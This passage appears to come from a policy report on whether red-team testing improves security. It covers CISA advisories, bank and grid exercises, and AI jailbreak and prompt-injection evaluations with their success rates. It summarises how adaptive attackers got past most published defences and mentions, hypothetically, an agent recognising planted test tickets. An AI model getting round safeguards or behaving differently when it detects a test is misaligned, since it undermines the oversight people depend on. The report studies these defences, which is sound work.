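Testing would produce this pattern if it strengthened the outer defences, which penetration tests examine, but not the response to an intruder, which they usually don't. But an organisation that tests itself regularly probably takes security seriously in other ways too, so testing may not be the cause.

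### Whether organisations fix what tests find

The federal agency in the July 2024 advisory made the most repairs. After the five-month covert attack, CISA's team spent three months working with the defenders. The agency deleted more than 30% of its service accounts as unnecessary and rebuilt whole groups of servers from scratch. By the time of an update to the advisory, it had also changed over 85% of service-account passwords. CISA also reports "measurable improvements in response times for known techniques", but gives no figures. The defenders made these improvements while the red team was helping them, and CISA has not said whether the improvements lasted.

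Some of the agency's early detection rules were narrow. After finding one of the red team's programs, defenders wrote rules that caught several similar programs but missed all six of the team's other remote-control tools. The defenders were used to an internal red team with particular habits, and a new opponent got past nearly all of their detection. AI developers have the same problem when they train a model to resist a fixed set of attacks.

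CISA's November 2024 advisory, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, describes a much worse case. Security staff had warned managers about outdated software on a web server, and the managers accepted the risk. The staff then set up a programme for outside researchers to report flaws, and one researcher broke in through that software. The break-in persuaded the managers to support a protective firewall, but staff set it to monitor attacks without blocking them.

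Somebody, probably a researcher in that programme, had also left a web shell (a hidden program that lets visitors run commands) on the server. When CISA's phishing failed, its red team found the web shell and used it to get in. The earlier testing had correctly identified the flaw, but the organisation didn't fix it, and the testing probably left a way in for intruders.

The same organisation did complete one small repair. It had an alert for new administrator accounts, but the alert was already off when the red team created one. Staff switched it on, the team created another account, and the alert worked. Repeating the test once gives reasonable evidence that an alert like this works, but it would not be enough for an AI agent.

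### Ten years of tests at British banks

The Bank of England has run CBEST long enough for an improvement to show, but its yearly reports are discouraging. The *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic security practices, and the *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) said that findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. The 2024 and 2025 reports both list weak or readable passwords, excessive permissions, unpatched systems, poorly separated networks, badly tuned monitoring and staff who fall for phishing.

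The 2025 report draws on 13 assessments and counts 469 successful attacker tactics, or about 36 per assessment. It warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place and advises firms to check that a repair has reduced their exposure.

These reports don't prove that CBEST has failed, because the firms tested can change from year to year, testers get better, and a team with months to attack a large bank will nearly always find something. The reports also list weaknesses without the number of firms that had each one, so a problem that had become half as common would still appear. If the regulators published anonymous results for firms that had been through CBEST twice, outsiders could see whether those firms did better in the second test.

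The only apparent improvement is in day-to-day threat intelligence work, and it is hard to trust. This work was among the areas where firms scored lowest in 2024, but most firms rated it their strongest area in 2025. The 2025 scores were self-assessments, and some of the firms may have differed between the two years.

The EU's compulsory tests are newer, so few banks will have a second result before 2028. That year would be a good time for European regulators to publish a comparison, if they start collecting the data in a consistent form now.

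### Cyber Storm and GridEx

CISA's Cyber Storm and the electricity industry's GridEx are coordination exercises. They are much larger than any red-team test, but nobody attacks a live system in either, and their organisers judge them mostly by what participants did and said.

More than 2,200 people took part in Cyber Storm IX in April 2024. The scenario was an attack on badly configured cloud services, with food and agriculture as the main target. CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) draws eight findings from observers' notes, questionnaires and discussions. Some are useful because they identify gaps in knowledge that operators are better off discovering before an attack. Many participants were surprised to learn how little a cloud company can see of a customer's data during an incident, and many didn't understand how the federal government coordinates its response.

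But CISA also lists as an achievement that the exercise "strengthened" preparedness "by exercising policies, processes, and procedures". This counts holding the exercise as evidence that it worked. HSToday's *CISA’s Cyber Storm X Marks Two Decades of National Cybersecurity Preparedness Exercises*, a republished announcement for the autumn 2026 exercise, has a section called "The Results Speak for Themselves" that presents testimonials as the results, including one from a state official who said the exercise had improved the agency's posture "tenfold".

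GridEx, too, can meet objectives without making the grid any safer. Daily Energy Insider's *NERC argues for greater coordination, review of emergency response plans nationwide* reports that the organisers of the 2019 exercise said it had met six of its seven objectives, including exercising response plans, engaging senior leaders and gathering lessons.

A few of GridEx's recommendations can be followed from one exercise to the next. Earlier reports had called for wider participation, and in November 2025 participation by small and medium-sized utilities rose by 70%, SecurityWeek reported. This is a real change, but only in attendance. Recommendations from the 2023 exercise also covered keeping voice and data links working in a crisis, according to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII’s security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*, and some participants had begun to act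 on that exercise's recommendations. Yet one objective of the 2025 exercise was still to document the current state of communications technology and find where it needed strengthening, according to the training company SANS. In March 2026 the organisers published the lessons from the 2025 exercise and the improvements planned for 2027, the American Public Power Association reported.

In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) criticised the follow-up to the first Cyber Storm exercise, held in 2006. Of 66 activities that the Department of Homeland Security had identified after the exercise, 16 were still under way and 7 were only planned. GAO warned that later exercises could repeat the same lessons.

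In 2020 GAO found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency had no formal way to track lessons and corrective actions from national exercises. The Department of Homeland Security has since set up a tracking system with deadlines, according to Legis1, but it doesn't release the exercises' results, so outsiders can't check whether the system works.

### Whether later attacks do less harm

No public study seems to compare real attacks on tested organisations with attacks on similar untested ones. Counting incidents wouldn't be enough to tell whether testing works. Better monitoring can make an organisation report more attacks, because it notices more of them. And if a regulator orders a test after a bad incident, the next year will probably be better even if the test achieved nothing, because more ordinary years tend to follow unusually bad ones.

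The closest rigorous evidence comes from phishing exercises. Researchers at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months. They randomly chose which employees would receive training after falling for a fake email. Training lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points on average. A red-team test is very different because it leads to changes in systems as well as people. But the trial shows that a widely used security exercise can achieve much less than its supporters expect, and that researchers can run a randomised study in a working hospital.

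Real attacks also raise the question of whether red teaming is the best use of the money. In July 2026 attackers targeted more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the US water sector, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026). Most commonly, they reached controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. A utility can find and fix this problem without a red team by listing its equipment and taking any such controller off the public internet. For a utility that hasn't done this, a $40,000 test of its AI would be a poor first purchase.

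CISA could start collecting better evidence at low cost. It knows which operators it has tested, and under the incident-reporting rule now being reviewed, it would also learn which ones suffer serious attacks. Comparing the two lists would show whether a larger study is worthwhile, but it wouldn't prove that the tests work, because tested operators differ from untested ones.

### Repeated attack and repair on AI

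AI developers can produce before-and-after data much faster than utilities can, because they can attack the old and new versions of a system thousands of times. In August 2025, Anthropic tested an agent that controls a web browser, using 123 test cases that covered 29 kinds of attack. Hidden instructions succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. The improvement is substantial, but it was measured only on a fixed set of cases.

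Anthropic had run a harder test on an earlier defence, a set of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours on a prototype, and none found a single method that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it. The revised filters cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

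In February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to get past the filters. Within about a week, four of the 339 participants had passed all eight levels, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. The filters made attacks much harder, but no one could have predicted from the 4.4% figure how long the filters would withstand people with time and a reward.

The UK's AISI directly measures the effort needed to get around a model's safeguards. In December 2025 it compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around the earlier model's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one's, a roughly 40-fold increase. They still succeeded, and nobody knows how much of the increase came from red teaming rather than other changes. For a utility, though, seven hours may be enough to deter a casual attacker or give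 defenders time to notice one.

Many other defences have performed poorly. In October 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop nearly all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The small-model experiment that Zorz described had a better result, but persistent attackers sometimes succeeded there too.

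All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the rates are out of date. The experiments are still good evidence that repeated red teaming can reduce attack success rates and make attackers work harder, but not that a repaired model will stay safe. None measured harm from real attacks.

### AI that controls infrastructure

No public study seems to have followed an AI system in a working plant through a test, a repair and a second test. The closest is Xia's study of a simulated power network. The first repair looked excellent until Xia designed an attack against it, and a second repair blocked most of the tailored attacks. The repairs helped, but anyone who stopped after the first one would have badly overestimated its value.

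In Lee and colleagues' simulated nuclear control room, the guardrails protected one language model but not another. A repair that works in one plant may therefore do little in another that has identical equipment but uses a different model.

Conventional red-team testing has reached the kind of data that such AI would use. In the November 2024 case, CISA's team gained access to a database that collects readings from plant equipment and feeds managers' decision-making dashboards. The team could have corrupted the readings, though it found no way to reach the equipment itself. If the organisation had used that data to train a fault detector or inform an AI assistant, an attacker might have been able to mislead the AI without access to the equipment. It is unclear from the advisory whether the organisation used the data in this way, and nobody tested how corrupted readings would affect an AI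 system.

### Volunteers and false confidence

The infrastructure organisations in CISA's advisories volunteered to be tested. They may be better prepared than average, since they need someone with the time to request a test and the confidence to face the results. If so, the advisories make infrastructure look safer than it is. But some may volunteer because they already suspect a problem, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell which is more common without testing a random sample.

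Selection matters even more for judging whether tests help. If utilities that request tests later suffer fewer attacks, the reason may be that they already had better managers. Even comparing utilities of the same size, budget and equipment would miss such differences, because management quality is hard to measure.

Critics also worry that passing a test creates false confidence, and the advisories partly support them. The federal agency's defenders could detect their own red team but almost nothing else, and the organisation with the outdated web server had a firewall that looked like a fix but blocked nothing. An AI agent that rejects 300 planted tickets could also give a utility's managers false confidence, especially if it had identified the tickets as a test.

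But an organisation that never tests can be overconfident too. Organization A's staff believed a genuine alert was false until CISA told them otherwise. The objection that testing breeds overconfidence is strongest against easy tests repeated by the same people with the same methods. It is a reason to report what a test left out and to change the testers from time to time. Researchers could find out whether tested managers are more overconfident than others by asking both groups to predict the result of the next attack.

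### A study that could settle the question

The most reliable way to find out whether the exercises improve resilience is to decide by lottery who gets tested first. There are too few testers to reach everyone at once, so some must wait, and a lottery is at least as fair as any other way of setting the order. There are also large groups of utilities to recruit from. Geller (2026) reported in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* that a new group is helping rural water utilities get free security support. The Texas pilot could also hold a lottery if it expands.

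Real harm is too rare to be the main outcome. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ is the proportion of untested utilities that suffer the harm and *p*₂ is the proportion of tested ones. Suppose one untested utility in 1,000 suffers a harmful attack each year and testing halves that. The study would need about 47,000 utilities in each group, nearly as many as all the community water systems in the United States.

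The result of a simulated attack by an independent team is a more practical outcome to measure. If the attack causes the defined harm at 60% of untested utilities but only 30% of tested ones, 40 utilities in each group are enough to detect the difference. If testing lowers the rate only to 45%, the study needs about 170 in each. These percentages are guesses, and a small pilot should refine them first.

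Suppose 80 waterworks take part, all with an AI agent like Larkmere's.

| Months | Group tested first (40 utilities) | Group tested later (40 utilities) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Red-team test | No test |
| 4–9 | Spends $25,000 on repairs the test suggests | Spends $25,000 on whatever security work it thinks best |
| 10–12 | Attack by an independent team | The same attack |
| 13–15 | No test | Red-team test |
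| 22–24 | Second independent attack, with new methods | The same attack |

Both groups get the same amount of money, because otherwise the study might only show that utilities with more money have better security. Equal funding also makes the comparison more useful, because a mandate has to be better than letting utilities spend the money on basics, such as taking controllers off the internet.

The independent team tests a copy of each utility's AI on a simulated plant, with the utility's real operators working at a training simulator. The team doesn't know which utilities have already been tested, and it uses attacks that the first testers never saw. It records whether the simulated water becomes unsafe and how long the staff take to notice and contain the problem. If it finds a dangerous flaw in the real plant, it tells the utility immediately, whichever group the utility is in.

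A third person checks how many of the flaws found in testing each utility had fixed by month nine, which helps explain a disappointing result. If the utilities fixed almost none, they need more help with repairs. If they fixed nearly all of them and the new attacks still worked, the testers were probably finding the wrong flaws.

The second attack shows whether the benefit lasts. By then, about 20 months have passed since the first group's test and about eight since the second group's. If the second group does much better, the benefit fades quickly and a three-year interval is too long. If both groups do equally well, a longer interval may be safe.

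Shared suppliers could bias the comparison. If a test in the first group leads a supplier to improve an agent that both groups use, the second group benefits without being tested, and the study underestimates the value of testing. The researchers should therefore assign all customers of the same AI product to the same group where they can. The study will then need more utilities, because customers of the same product tend to have similar results. Where a few suppliers dominate the market, the study can still measure how testing affects utilities' own permissions, procedures and staff.

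The study would cost about $6.8 million, not counting staff time or a shared simulator. This assumes Larkmere's fictional price of $40,000 per test, plus $20,000 for each utility's two independent attacks and the $25,000 for security work. The total is about 7% of the $100 million that the AI Cyber Defense Act would authorise.

Utilities that volunteer would still differ from those that never sign up. If Congress passed a mandate, it could solve this problem by phasing in the requirement and assigning each utility a random start date. The first three years would then provide evidence about reluctant utilities too, before the government had to decide whether to keep the rule.
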